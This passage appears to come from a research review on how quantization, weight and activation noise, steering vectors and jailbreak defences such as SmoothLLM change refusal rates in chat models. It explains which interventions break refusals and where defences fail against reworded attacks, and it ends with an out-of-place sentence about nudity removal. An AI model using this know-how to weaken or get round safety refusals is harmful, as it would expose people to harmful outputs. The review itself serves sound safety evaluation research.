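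The order of the prompts can change labels. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran 520 harmful requests through SmolLM2-1.7B in batches of eight, then shuffled the order and ran them again. At 16 bits, 92% of the replies stayed identical and one label changed. With a common 8-bit format that rounds activations as well as weights, 4% stayed identical and 35 labels changed, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other. In both orders, the 8-bit model's refusal rate was 9 to 10 percentage points higher than the 16-bit model's.

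That rise also shows that quantizing to 8 bits is not always a null change. Kaya's 8-bit format, which rounds only the weights, served as one, but the other format produced a real shift in SmolLM2's rate.

Comparing the two copies prompt by prompt and counting the changes in each direction addresses the problem of unstable labels. In the main Llama test, 67 of the 400 labels changed, 54 from compliance to non-compliance and 13 the other way. If rounding had no net effect, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 4.5 times in ten million.

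### Building errors of the same size

This shows that the 4-bit copy behaves differently, but the cause could still be the size of the change to the weights rather than its pattern. Kaya started with the rounding error itself to separate the two.

The 4-bit format splits the weights into groups of 64 and rounds each weight to the nearest of sixteen evenly spaced values, which run from the group's lowest weight to its highest. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the allowed values are 0.05 apart, so a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10, a rounding error of −0.02. If W is the original weights and E is their rounding errors, the 4-bit model's weights are W + E.

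Kaya then changed E in several ways and added each version to a full-precision copy of the model. The table tracks four invented weights from one group.

| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 0.120 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.410 |
| Real rounding, W + E | 0.100 | 0.300 | −0.050 | 0.400 |
| Mirror image, W − E | 0.140 | 0.280 | −0.090 | 0.420 |
| Half the error, W + ½E | 0.110 | 0.295 | −0.060 | 0.405 |
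| Double the error, W + 2E | 0.080 | 0.310 | −0.030 | 0.390 |
| Shuffled error | 0.130 | 0.310 | −0.080 | 0.390 |
| Gaussian error | 0.117 | 0.316 | −0.079 | 0.425 |

The Gaussian errors are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, scaled to change each row of weights by the same total amount as rounding did.

One check on the procedure was to add the real error to a full-precision model, which should then behave like the 4-bit copy. It did, complying 10.7 points less often than the original. The drop in compliance therefore comes from the error in the weights, not from the software that runs 4-bit models.

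### Ruling out size

The table shows Llama's results on the 400 jailbreak prompts. Loss measures how badly a copy predicts the original model's replies to harmless prompts, so a rise in loss is a rough sign of general damage.

| Error added | Change in compliance (points) | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Real (4-bit copy) | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| Half | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| Double | −17.8 | 0.224 |
| Mirror image | +3.7 | 0.061 |
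| Shuffled, three versions | −7.3, −6.0, −1.0 | 0.066 to 0.069 |
| Gaussian, three versions | +0.3, +0.8, +6.5 | 0.061 to 0.067 |

The distance the weights moved doesn't by itself explain the drop in compliance. The mirror image and the six random versions moved the weights as far as the real error, which lowered compliance by about ten points. But the random versions lowered it by only 1.1 points on average, and the mirror image probably raised it. Judging by the loss, all seven also did more general damage than the real error, so greater damage of that kind can't explain the real error's larger effect.

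The scaled copies support the same conclusion. Halving the error roughly halved its effect, and doubling the error increased it. A straight line through zero, with a slope of −7.2 points per unit of error, passes through the 95% intervals for the mirror image and for all three sizes of the real error.

Based on the real error and its mirror image, 7.0 points of the fall in compliance depend on the error's direction and 3.3 do not. General damage should lower compliance whichever way the weights move, so it belongs in the 3.3 points and could account for about a third of the fall, with a 95% interval from zero to 6.6 points. The double-size error suggests that general damage explains less than that. Damage that does not depend on sign usually grows with the square of a small error, so doubling the error should have lowered compliance by about 2 × 7.0 + 4 × 3.3 = 27 points. It lowered compliance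 by 17.8 points, and the upper end of the interval for that drop is 22.5.

### Why this is not targeting

The rounding procedure uses only the weights. It has no information about which prompts are harmful, so it cannot aim at them. Its error can still push the model towards refusal, for a reason that applies to any small change. Let gᵢ be the amount by which compliance changes per unit change in weight i. For a small error, the total effect is roughly

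g₁E₁ + g₂E₂ + g₃E₃ + …

summed over billions of weights. Most of the positive and negative terms cancel, and what remains can have either sign. Reversing every error reverses the sum, and halving every error halves it. That would be just as true of a random error. The Gaussian version that raised compliance by 6.5 points would presumably lower it if someone flipped its sign, and nobody would conclude that random noise targets refusal.

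The mirror image and the scaled copies therefore show that this particular pattern of errors matters, not only its size. To conclude that rounding errors in general make Llama more likely to refuse, we would need to know how unusual the real error is among errors of its size. The six random versions have a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts the real error 1.8 standard deviations from their average. If the real error were a seventh random draw, it would have the largest effect of the seven one time in seven. Kaya's interval for the gap between real and random errors, 5.9 to 12.3 points, makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, not from having only six random versions.

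Other 4-bit formats produce different errors, so their effects on Llama vary. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose the rounded values, and Q4_K_M is a popular format for running models on personal computers. Compliance fell by 16.0 points with MXFP4 and by 5.2 with GPTQ, but it rose by 1.0 with AWQ and by 2.5 with Q4_K_M, though both increases were within chance. The claim that 4-bit quantization makes Llama refuse more is therefore too broad.

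Measuring the models' internal activations did not reveal a mechanism either. Kaya measured how far each copy's activations lay along the direction that governs refusal, just before the reply began. As expected, the real error moved Llama slightly towards refusal and the mirror image moved it slightly away. But the double-size error also moved it away from refusal, even though that copy complied least of all. Prosvirnin and colleagues found no common pattern in how well six models internally separated dangerous from harmless prompts. Rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing. At 4 bits, the separation got worse in one small model, improved in the one that had lost its refusals, and barely changed in the other four.

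### Quality scores as a warning

Developers often check a compressed model's general quality first and test its safety only if something looks wrong. This shortcut can fail, as with the half-size error in Llama, which barely changed the loss but cut compliance by 5.8 points. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested the shortcut on 51 model-format combinations from six models of up to 7 billion parameters.

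In nine of the 51, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by between 12 and 68 points. Seven of these nine used AWQ or GPTQ. The most extreme was a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points as its refusals fell by 68. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model write that much better, so the quality score may be misleading. It compares the wording of a reply with a reference answer, and a damaged model can score well on that without writing well.

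Kadadekar gives more prominence to another finding, that all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Mixed signs like these would be likely even if quality and safety were unrelated. The sign in each model would then be like a coin toss, and six tosses give at least one head and one tail 97% of the time. The result counts against a strong, consistent link but is no evidence that the link runs in opposite directions in different models.

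The same model and method can also give different results in different studies. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 refused over 20 points less often than the original. Kaya's AWQ copy showed no clear change, and the GPTQ copy complied less. One study used direct requests and the other used jailbreaks, and the copies were made with different software. The studies agree better on Q4_K_M, which changed the refusal rate by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models, according to a language-model judge.

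These cases are evidence against the fragility explanation. The models' ability to refuse broke while they could still write ordinary text, so general damage would have increased harmful output. The cases also complicate damage-matched controls, because two copies of a model with equal quality scores can refuse at very different rates.

### Rounding the attention cache

Quantization can also apply to activations. A chat model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recomputing them for each new token, and storing this cache with fewer bits saves a lot of memory in long conversations. The weights don't change, but every later token depends on slightly wrong keys and values. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) tested this form of quantization in eleven models.

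The table shows three of them. The harmful prompts are 320 direct requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and the safe prompts are the same 250 alarming-sounding requests that Kaya used.

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 bits | 6.4 | 65.3% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | 7.2 | 65.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 31 | 76.6% | 30.4% |
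| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 bits | 1,634 | 34.7% | 85.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 16 bits | 5.3 | 44.1% | 2.0% |
| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 6.7 | 33.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 16 bits | 6.5 | 62.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 44,985 | 18.1% | 97.2% |

With a 3-bit cache, Llama's refusal rate on harmful prompts rose by 11 percentage points, but its refusals of safe prompts quadrupled and its perplexity rose almost fivefold. An evaluator who saw only the first result could report it as a working safety intervention. About 67% of the compliant replies to harmful prompts survived, against 75% of the answers to safe ones, which puts t at roughly 0.9. General damage would produce nearly all of the apparent gain.

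At 3 bits, the refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped to about half its original value. The same kind of damage therefore moved the safety score in opposite directions at two strengths, which a test at a single strength would have missed.

Xu and colleagues mostly report the share of original refusals that turned into compliance, which leaves out changes from compliance to refusal. Their leading example of harm that barely showed in perplexity is Mistral-7B. With a 4-bit cache, it lost 15.2% of its refusals on another set of 520 harmful prompts, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. But its overall refusal rate only fell from 63.1% to 61.9%, because about 50 prompts moved from refusal to compliance and about 44 moved the other way. Chance easily explains that difference. Mixtral-8x7B lost 10.6% of its refusals, but its overall rate did not change. Both results look more like unstable labels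 than a loss of safety.

In at least one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the damage to refusal depends on which layers are quantized. A 4-bit cache turned 90.3% of refusals into compliance. Keeping the first two of the 28 layers at full precision cut this to 1.9%, while protecting two layers chosen by how much attention they received left it at 88.9%. Refusal may be vulnerable in the first layers, but the 4-bit cache had broken the whole model, with a perplexity of 44,985, so protecting those layers might repair ordinary text just as well.

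### Harmful answers or incoherent text

A model that stops refusing is dangerous only if it gives usable harmful answers instead. Xu and colleagues used a classifier that labels each reply as either refusing or complying, with no label for gibberish. The 2-bit Llama had a perplexity of 1,634, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,634 equally likely tokens at every step. It seems unlikely that such a model could write working instructions.

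The results on the safe prompts support this suspicion. The 2-bit Llama refused 85.2% of them, while the published flip rates imply that it refused between 51% and 56% of their 200 harmful counterparts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model could no longer tell harmful from safe prompts, but such a model should refuse both equally often. The higher refusal rate on safe prompts makes more sense if the replies were garbled and the classifier labelled them as compliance after a harmful prompt and as a failure to help after a safe one.

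Their human check suggests the opposite. Two annotators labelled 200 replies under a rule that counted garbled text as refusal, and they agreed with the classifier on 94% of them. For Gemma-2-9B with a 2-bit cache, the human labels and the classifier both showed a 92% loss of refusals, despite a perplexity of about 2,600. However, 200 replies across four models are too few to produce some of the paper's human-labelled rates directly, such as 1.0% for Llama at 4 bits, so those rates must involve some extrapolation. A third label for incoherent text, which Kaya's judge had, would settle the question.

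Yi-1.5-9B is a more convincing case of lost safety. With a 3-bit cache, its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell by 11 points, while its perplexity rose only from 5.3 to 6.7 and it refused no more safe prompts than before. Its replies to the harmful prompts it no longer refused were probably coherent, and some were probably harmful.

Abbas and colleagues estimated how the refusals lost when weights are rounded divide up. They gave 520 harmful requests to eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Using a keyword detector, which looks for phrases such as "I cannot", they found that 4-bit rounding lowered the refusal rate by 4.7 points on average. The detector's first version recognised only a third of the refusals in a hand-labelled sample chosen to include hard cases. It missed refusals that contained curly apostrophes or came after a long preamble. The corrected version recognised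 80%.

To find out what the detector was really counting, they sorted all 12,480 replies into four groups, according to whether the detector saw a refusal and whether Llama Guard saw harm. People labelled 90 of the replies, which gave an estimate of the share of truly harmful ones in each group. If half of a group is harmful and the group grows from 10% to 12% of all replies after rounding, it adds one point to the harmful total. Adding up the groups gave this breakdown:

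| What replaced the detected refusals | Points | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 2.6 | 55% |
| Replies that neither refused nor did harm | 1.0 | 21% |
| Refusals that the detector missed | 1.1 | 23% |

Roughly half of the measured loss was therefore a real loss of safety. This estimate depends on each group having the same share of harmful replies before and after rounding. If that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits in every group, the increase in harmful answers would disappear. The labelled sample is far too small to rule this out. WildGuard, a larger classifier, supports the direction of the result, with a 3.9-point rise in harmful replies.

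The averages don't show how much the models differed. The share of harmful requests that were not refused rose by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B but barely changed in four of the eight models. On safe prompts, the average refusal rate hardly changed, but Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 22.4 points more of them and Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 15.2 points fewer, even though the two models are from the same family and were rounded in the same way.

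## Random noise and random steering inside chat models

Researchers can add random noise to a model's weights or activations and observe what fails first. They can choose the size of this noise, whereas the number format determines the error from rounding weights. In chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, refusal often fails before the ability to write a harmful answer, so noise can increase harmful output.

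### Refusal and content can fail separately

A chat model gives a harmful answer only if it doesn't refuse and then writes something coherent and harmful. If R is the probability of refusal and C is the probability that an attempted answer succeeds, then

harmful rate = (1 − R) × C

Noise can lower both R and C. The table uses invented numbers to compare a model with refusal training to one without it, for which R is always zero.

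| Noise | R | C | Harmful rate with refusal training | Harmful rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1% | 95% |
| Mild | 0.95 | 0.93 | 5% | 93% |
| Strong | 0.60 | 0.60 | 24% | 60% |
| Extreme | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4% | 5% |

Mild noise increases harmful output in a model with refusal training, because the model attempts answers five times as often and the noise spoils only about 2% of them. Harmful output falls again once the noise is strong enough to ruin the text. In a model without refusal training, noise can only reduce harmful output.

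The effect also depends on how often the model refuses before the intervention. A model that refuses 99% of plain harmful requests could answer many more of them if it stops refusing. But if a model already answers half of its jailbreak prompts, it can at most double that number, so the damage to its answers is more likely to outweigh the lost refusals.

### Why a random vector is the natural control

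Steering adds a vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs:

new activation = x + αv

Here x is the original activation, v is a vector of length 1, and α sets the strength. To steer towards a trait, researchers often average the activations for text that shows the trait and subtract the average for text that doesn't. The difference, scaled to length 1, can serve as v.

A random v with the same α moves the activation just as far but carries no information about the trait. It is also nearly orthogonal to any particular direction. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between a random vector and the direction that controls refusal is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

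A large random vector can still weaken refusal indirectly, through general damage to the activation. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation and three quarters as long, their sum is √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long as the original activation. The next layer rescales its input to a standard length, which shrinks everything the model had computed so far, including the refusal signal, to 80% of its normal strength.

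### Random steering raised harmful compliance

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 random steering vectors on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Random steering raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Averaged over all vectors and requests, the rate was 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

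These vectors were half to three quarters as long as the average activation, yet Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than 1%. MMLU requires only a single letter per answer, so its score might not reflect damage to longer replies. But the judge, another language model, counted incoherent replies as safe, and people who checked its labels agreed with 94% of the "harmful" ones, so most of the replies counted in the 4.6% were readable and harmful.

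Falcon3-7B's harmful compliance on a single test prompt rose to a peak of 3%, then fell as stronger steering turned its replies into nonsense. This matches the pattern predicted in the table above.

The 0% compliance rate without steering may overstate how stable the refusals were, because the team used greedy decoding and took one reply per request. Larsen, in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four chat models under 20 combinations of random seed and sampling temperature. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts got a refusal in some runs and compliance in others. Some of the refusals that random steering broke may have been just as close to the boundary between refusal and compliance.

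Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many directions, each meant to represent a recognisable concept. Harmful compliance averaged 4.6%, the same as with random vectors. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the team added the features at a later layer, and random steering had less effect in late layers. In a comparison at the same layer and strength, on one prompt, the features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors did, so steering with a harmless concept was no safer than steering at random.

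The features that broke refusals had almost no overlap with the known refusal direction, which fits the idea that they weakened refusal indirectly. But uniform weakening can't fully explain the results, because different vectors broke different refusals. The most disruptive feature broke refusals for 35 of the 100 requests, and features that broke refusals in one category of harm seldom did so in others.

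Steering did the most damage in the early and middle layers. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training, and similarly found that blocks in the middle of the network transferred most of the refusal behaviour. Copying additional safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal, so the blocks depend on one another, and disturbing one could disrupt the others.

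These results affect how to read a random control in a chat model. Suppose an intervention lowers harmful compliance from 10% to 2%, while a random vector of the same length raises it to 14%. The control then reproduces (10 − 14)/(10 − 2), or −50%, of the fall. General damage would explain none of the fall, and the intervention would have lowered compliance despite doing some damage that raises it.

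### Rotation in a chosen plane and a random one

In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) rotated activations instead of adding vectors to them. At many points in the network, they subtracted a model's average activation on 512 harmless instructions from its average on 416 harmful ones. They used the difference most similar to the others as the refusal direction, and the direction along which the differences varied most across layers as a second direction. These two directions define a plane. The method rotates the part of each activation that lies in this plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged.

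They tested six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 104 other harmful requests, changing the angle in steps of 10 degrees. Over the full circle, the models moved from refusing to complying and back, although the effect was weak in Gemma-2-9B. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up at every angle. The main exception was Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse over about a third of the circle.

Rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models, so the choice of plane matters. However, rotating by the same angle in the random plane and the refusal plane may change activations by different amounts. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a random plane typically contains only √(2/4096), or 2.2%, of an activation's length, so even a half turn moves the activation by only 4.4% of its length. The refusal plane probably contains much more, since Vu and Nguyen built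 it from directions along which activations differ strongly.

That difference in size could explain why their result differs from that of *The Rogue Scalpel*, where random vectors moved activations by 50% to 75% of their length. The comparison is rough, because Vu and Nguyen rotated activations at every layer and the small changes could add up. A better control would apply a random change as large as the one that rotation in the refusal plane produces. If the model still refused, size could not explain the effect of rotating in that plane.

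Vu and Nguyen also found that the unsteered models assigned lower perplexity to the harmful replies than to refusals. They interpret this to mean that safety training masks harmful behaviour without removing it. Perplexity is weak evidence for this, because the two kinds of reply differ in length and style. The steering results are better evidence, since a model that had lost the ability to write harmful answers could not regain it through a rotation.

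### Noise in the weights

Small random changes to the weights can leave refusal intact. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, so a strength of 0.1 means the noise is a tenth as large as the weights. They then tested each altered model on 80 plain harmful requests and checked the replies for standard refusal phrases.

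As random noise moved the weights away from their original values, refusal stayed almost constant up to a certain distance, then collapsed abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the flat region a "safety basin". Scores on maths, history and policy questions peaked at the original weights and declined gradually. Whether refusal or general ability was more fragile therefore depended on the amount of noise. Within the basin, general ability declined before refusal did, but beyond its edge, refusal disappeared while the models still wrote fluent text.

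The sudden drop may occur because refusals are so similar to one another. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes them as formulaic responses that depend on a coarse signal of harm and little else in the prompt. If 80 plain requests all trigger the same response with similar margins, the refusals should fail at about the same noise level. Answers to knowledge questions depend on different facts with different margins, so they should fail at different noise levels.

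The size of the drop is uncertain because phrase matching counts any reply without a stock refusal as a successful attack. The flatness of the basin also depends on the requests. Before any noise, Llama-3-8B complied with only about two of a larger set of 520 requests, so most of its refusals probably had plenty of margin. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found no such tolerance in the same model. Weight noise, activation noise and quantization all made attacks succeed more often, generally more at higher strengths.

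Tests with random noise can also make a model look safer than it is. *AsFT* (2025) reports that models stayed safe under large weight changes along the line between their weights before and after safety training, but only under small changes in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. Random noise moves the weights little in that harmful direction, so a model that keeps refusing under noise may still stop refusing after a deliberate change of the same size.

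Peng and colleagues found the opposite effect for jailbreak prompts, which often failed after small changes to the model's weights. This fits the idea that anything tuned to the exact weights is fragile, including an attack, although only four of the prompts worked on the original Llama-2. Others have proposed noise as a defence, including Hase, Rashid and colleagues in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2024).

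### Little evidence on dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Developers normally use it only in training, and many current models, including the Llama family, have no dropout layers. There is little evidence about how dropout affects a finished chat model, and no study seems to have directly tested its effect on refusal.

The nearest test, in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025), measured ability. It switched on dropout in a model trained without it, zeroing 1% of the outputs in some of the upper layers. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 70.1% to 67.5%, but was 70.8% with additive noise. The paper suggests that dropout does more harm because it can delete an important value entirely. The two kinds of noise may also have differed in size. Zeroing a random 1% of a vector's entries typically changes it by a tenth of its length, so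 the comparison is fair only if the additive noise was equally large.

*SafeStart* (2026) studies a related change in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised subnetworks. Using only about two thirds of the usual number saves computing time, and the paper treats lost safety as a drawback of doing so. Like dropout, this removes parts of the network, but the model's routing scores determine which parts remain, so it can't replace a random test.

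### Safety side effects of ordinary steering vectors

People usually steer models for reasons unrelated to harm, such as making them more open or less sycophantic. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied steering vectors for such traits to six chat models and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. Depending on the trait, the success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The shifts were mostly below 15 points for plain requests, and the largest shifts occurred with jailbreak prompts.

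In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in safety effects. Vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks more successful, and vectors pointing towards it made them less so. Judging by the published p-values, these fits use only about nine vectors per model, and they come from the jailbreak that gave the clearest pattern. In the sixth and smallest model, cosine similarity explained almost none of the variation.

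Removing the overlapping part of the vectors reduced their effect on safety by only 11% to 25%. The overlap may therefore partly indicate the presence of other components that also weaken refusal. Li and colleagues also suggest that later layers can rebuild the removed part.

The safer vectors did not necessarily target harmful concepts. One that pointed towards refusal also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, as the 3-bit cache did in Llama.

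Their main experiments include no random vectors, but later data allow a reversal test like the one for 4-bit rounding errors. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, added vectors for three traits (accepting correction, seeking power and self-awareness) and then reversed them. The table averages the published changes over the traits, plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. Of the last two columns, both calculated for this report, the first uses half the difference between the changes from the added and reversed vectors, and the second uses the average of those changes.

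| Model | Attack success, unsteered | Change, vector added | Change, vector reversed | Depends on direction | Does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | +10.5 | −7.6 | 9.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | +17.8 | −5.0 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | +11.0 | +3.4 | 3.8 | 7.2 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the safety loss depended on the vector's direction. In Llama, steering in either direction made attacks more successful, as general damage to refusal would. The last column overstates such damage for the two models that started with low attack success, because a rate of 1.5% can't fall by 11 points. But that limit can't explain why the reversed vectors raised Llama's rate.

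Li and Kasneci then tried to separate the safety cost from the intended effect. They searched for a single direction r to remove from each steering vector:

new v = v − (r·v)r

They rescaled the result to its original length. The search favoured directions whose removal made replies to harmful requests more likely to start with refusal words. It also limited how much the intended behaviour changed and how much refusals of harmless requests increased.

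| Attack success | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the intended effect on average, depending on the model. They raised refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests by about 4 points at most compared with the original vectors. Without the limits on side effects, attack success in a test on Llama fell slightly below its unsteered level, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

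Much of the loss of safety can therefore be separated from the steering effect. It is less certain that the method only removes a harmful component, because both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering. The correction probably also adds a push towards refusal, which the search rewarded. The main experiments lack a useful control, which would remove an equally large part of the vector in a random direction. Picking r at random would not be enough, because a random direction overlaps so little with v that removing it would change almost nothing.

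Testing a steered model only on plain harmful requests can miss damage to its safety. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five methods of steering models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused plain harmful requests, but they became substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. This happened even when the training examples included harmful requests that the model should still refuse.

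Smaller margins on jailbreak prompts could explain the gap. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a mechanism consistent with this explanation. Steering towards compliance or a particular output format made agreeable or structured opening words more likely and words that begin a refusal less likely. It also moved the internal representations of harmful requests closer to those of harmless ones, even though the steering vectors came only from harmless data.

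## Jailbreak defences based on prompt noise and pruning

Peng and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts often stop working after small random changes to a model's weights. Small changes to the prompt's own text can have the same effect. Two defences from 2023 and 2024 rely on this fragility. SmoothLLM randomly edits the prompt, and "Pruning for Protection" removes some of the model's weights. An attack can be fragile even when the harmful answer it asks for is not, so the success of these defences does not necessarily support the fragility explanation, even though neither defence locates harmful content.

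### How SmoothLLM works

Some jailbreaks append a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request. An automated search tunes the string to the model, typically over about 256,000 queries. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that such strings often fail once a few of their characters change. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the whole prompt.
2. Randomly edit q% of the characters in each copy by inserting new characters, replacing scattered ones or overwriting one continuous stretch.
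3. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each reply complies with the harmful request.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the replies that agree with it.

The mathematics starts from a simplified definition. An attack string S is k-unstable if the attack fails exactly when at least k of its characters change:

attack with S′ fails ⇔ d(S, S′) ≥ k

Here S′ is the edited string, and d counts the positions at which the two strings differ. If each edited copy independently breaks the attack with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

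P = Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t)

The sum runs from t = N/2, rounded up, to t = N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies, the attack must fail in at least six. For α = 0.8, the terms for six to eleven failures are

0.039 + 0.111 + 0.221 + 0.295 + 0.236 + 0.086 = 0.988

An edit that breaks the string 80% of the time therefore gives a defence that works about 99% of the time. The vote helps only when α is above one half:

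| Chance that one copy breaks the attack (α) | Chance that the vote over 11 copies stops it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 99% |

The value of α depends on how many edits land in the attack string. In Robey and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, the average prompt had 168 characters, about 96 of them in the attack string. Replacing 10% of the characters means 16 edits, about nine of which hit the string. If k is 8, α is about 0.8. This calculation uses the standard formula for sampling without replacement, because the SmoothLLM paper's formula for α miscounts the ways to place the edits.

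The 99% applies to a single string with α = 0.8, not to a set of strings whose α averages 0.8. If edits always broke one half of the strings and broke the other half 60% of the time, the average α would still be 0.8, but the vote would stop only 88% of the attacks.

Real strings are also not perfectly k-unstable. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) measured how often attacks on Llama-2 and Vicuna, another early chat model, survived different numbers of edits. Success declined gradually and did not drop to zero at any threshold. For scattered replacements in Llama-2, the fitted curve gives a success rate of about 4% after six edits and 2% after ten, and levels off at 1.3%. The paper therefore allows a small probability ε that an attack survives k or more edits, which multiplies the lower bound on α by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the α of 0.8 becomes 0.76, and the guarantee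 for 11 copies falls from 98.8% to 97.2%.

Some of the remaining 1.3% may be scoring errors. Robey and colleagues noticed that heavily edited prompts often led the model to reply that the question made no sense. They scored these attacks by phrase matching, which can count such a reply as a successful jailbreak.

### The request survives the edits

A plainly worded request does not depend on exact characters. "How do I bake bread?" has 20 characters, and after two random replacements it might read "Hpw do I bake br%ad?", which a chat model can still understand. SmoothLLM works because random replacements break the attack string but leave the harmful request understandable, so the model refuses it. If a model would answer the plain request anyway, breaking the string does not prevent the harmful answer.

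SmoothLLM is poor evidence that harmful content is fragile. Its perturbations are already untargeted, so a random control would only repeat them. A more useful comparison would test it on jailbreak prompts that still work when reworded and on harmless instructions.

In the original tests, SmoothLLM lowered the success rate of attack strings from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama-2 to below 1% on both. Against attacks written in ordinary language, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it did much better on GPT-3.5.

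*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with a newer model and a newer attack. The table shows percentages without and with SmoothLLM. Both reworded attacks use ordinary language.

| Model | Attack strings succeed | Older reworded attack succeeds | Newer reworded attack succeeds | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
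| Vicuna | 95.2 → 8.6 | 98 → 52 | 80 → 52 | 38.1 → 19.8 |
| Llama-2 | 49.4 → 0.8 | 12 → 6 | 31 → 24 | 36.6 → 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | not reported | 56 → 34 | 64 → 56 | 63.2 → 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19.4 → 12.0 | 32 → 24 | 60 → 53 | 61.6 → 31.3 |

SmoothLLM was clearly selective on Vicuna, where 9% of the successful attack strings survived, compared with 52% of the correctly followed harmless instructions (a targeting factor t of about 0.17). On Qwen2.5, the newest of the four models, it did more damage to ordinary use than to the attacks. There, 62% of the attack strings survived but only 51% of the harmless instructions, so t was about 1.2. For the newer reworded attack, t was about 1.7.

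The test on harmless prompts makes t look worse because it checks precise requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lowercase. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the edits altered the word "all" in that instruction, and the model wrote the letter with ordinary capitals. The letter failed for missing that one requirement, but a harmful answer with a similar flaw could still count as a successful jailbreak.

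The result for attack strings on Qwen2.5 is also hard to interpret. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of attack on larger Qwen2.5 models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. The models complied but wrote about unrelated topics, such as Marvel characters. Phrase matching would count these replies as successes too.

Lin and colleagues' defence rewrites each edited copy in normal language before the model sees it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. If most copies lead to compliance, the system answers the original prompt. With the simplest version, Qwen2.5 scored 52.4% on harmless instructions, compared with 31.3% under SmoothLLM. Attack strings succeeded 3.1% of the time, and the reworded attacks did no better than under SmoothLLM. Most of SmoothLLM's harm to ordinary use was therefore unnecessary for the safety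 gain. Similarly, in nudity removal, repairing DES restored composition without bringing back much nudity.

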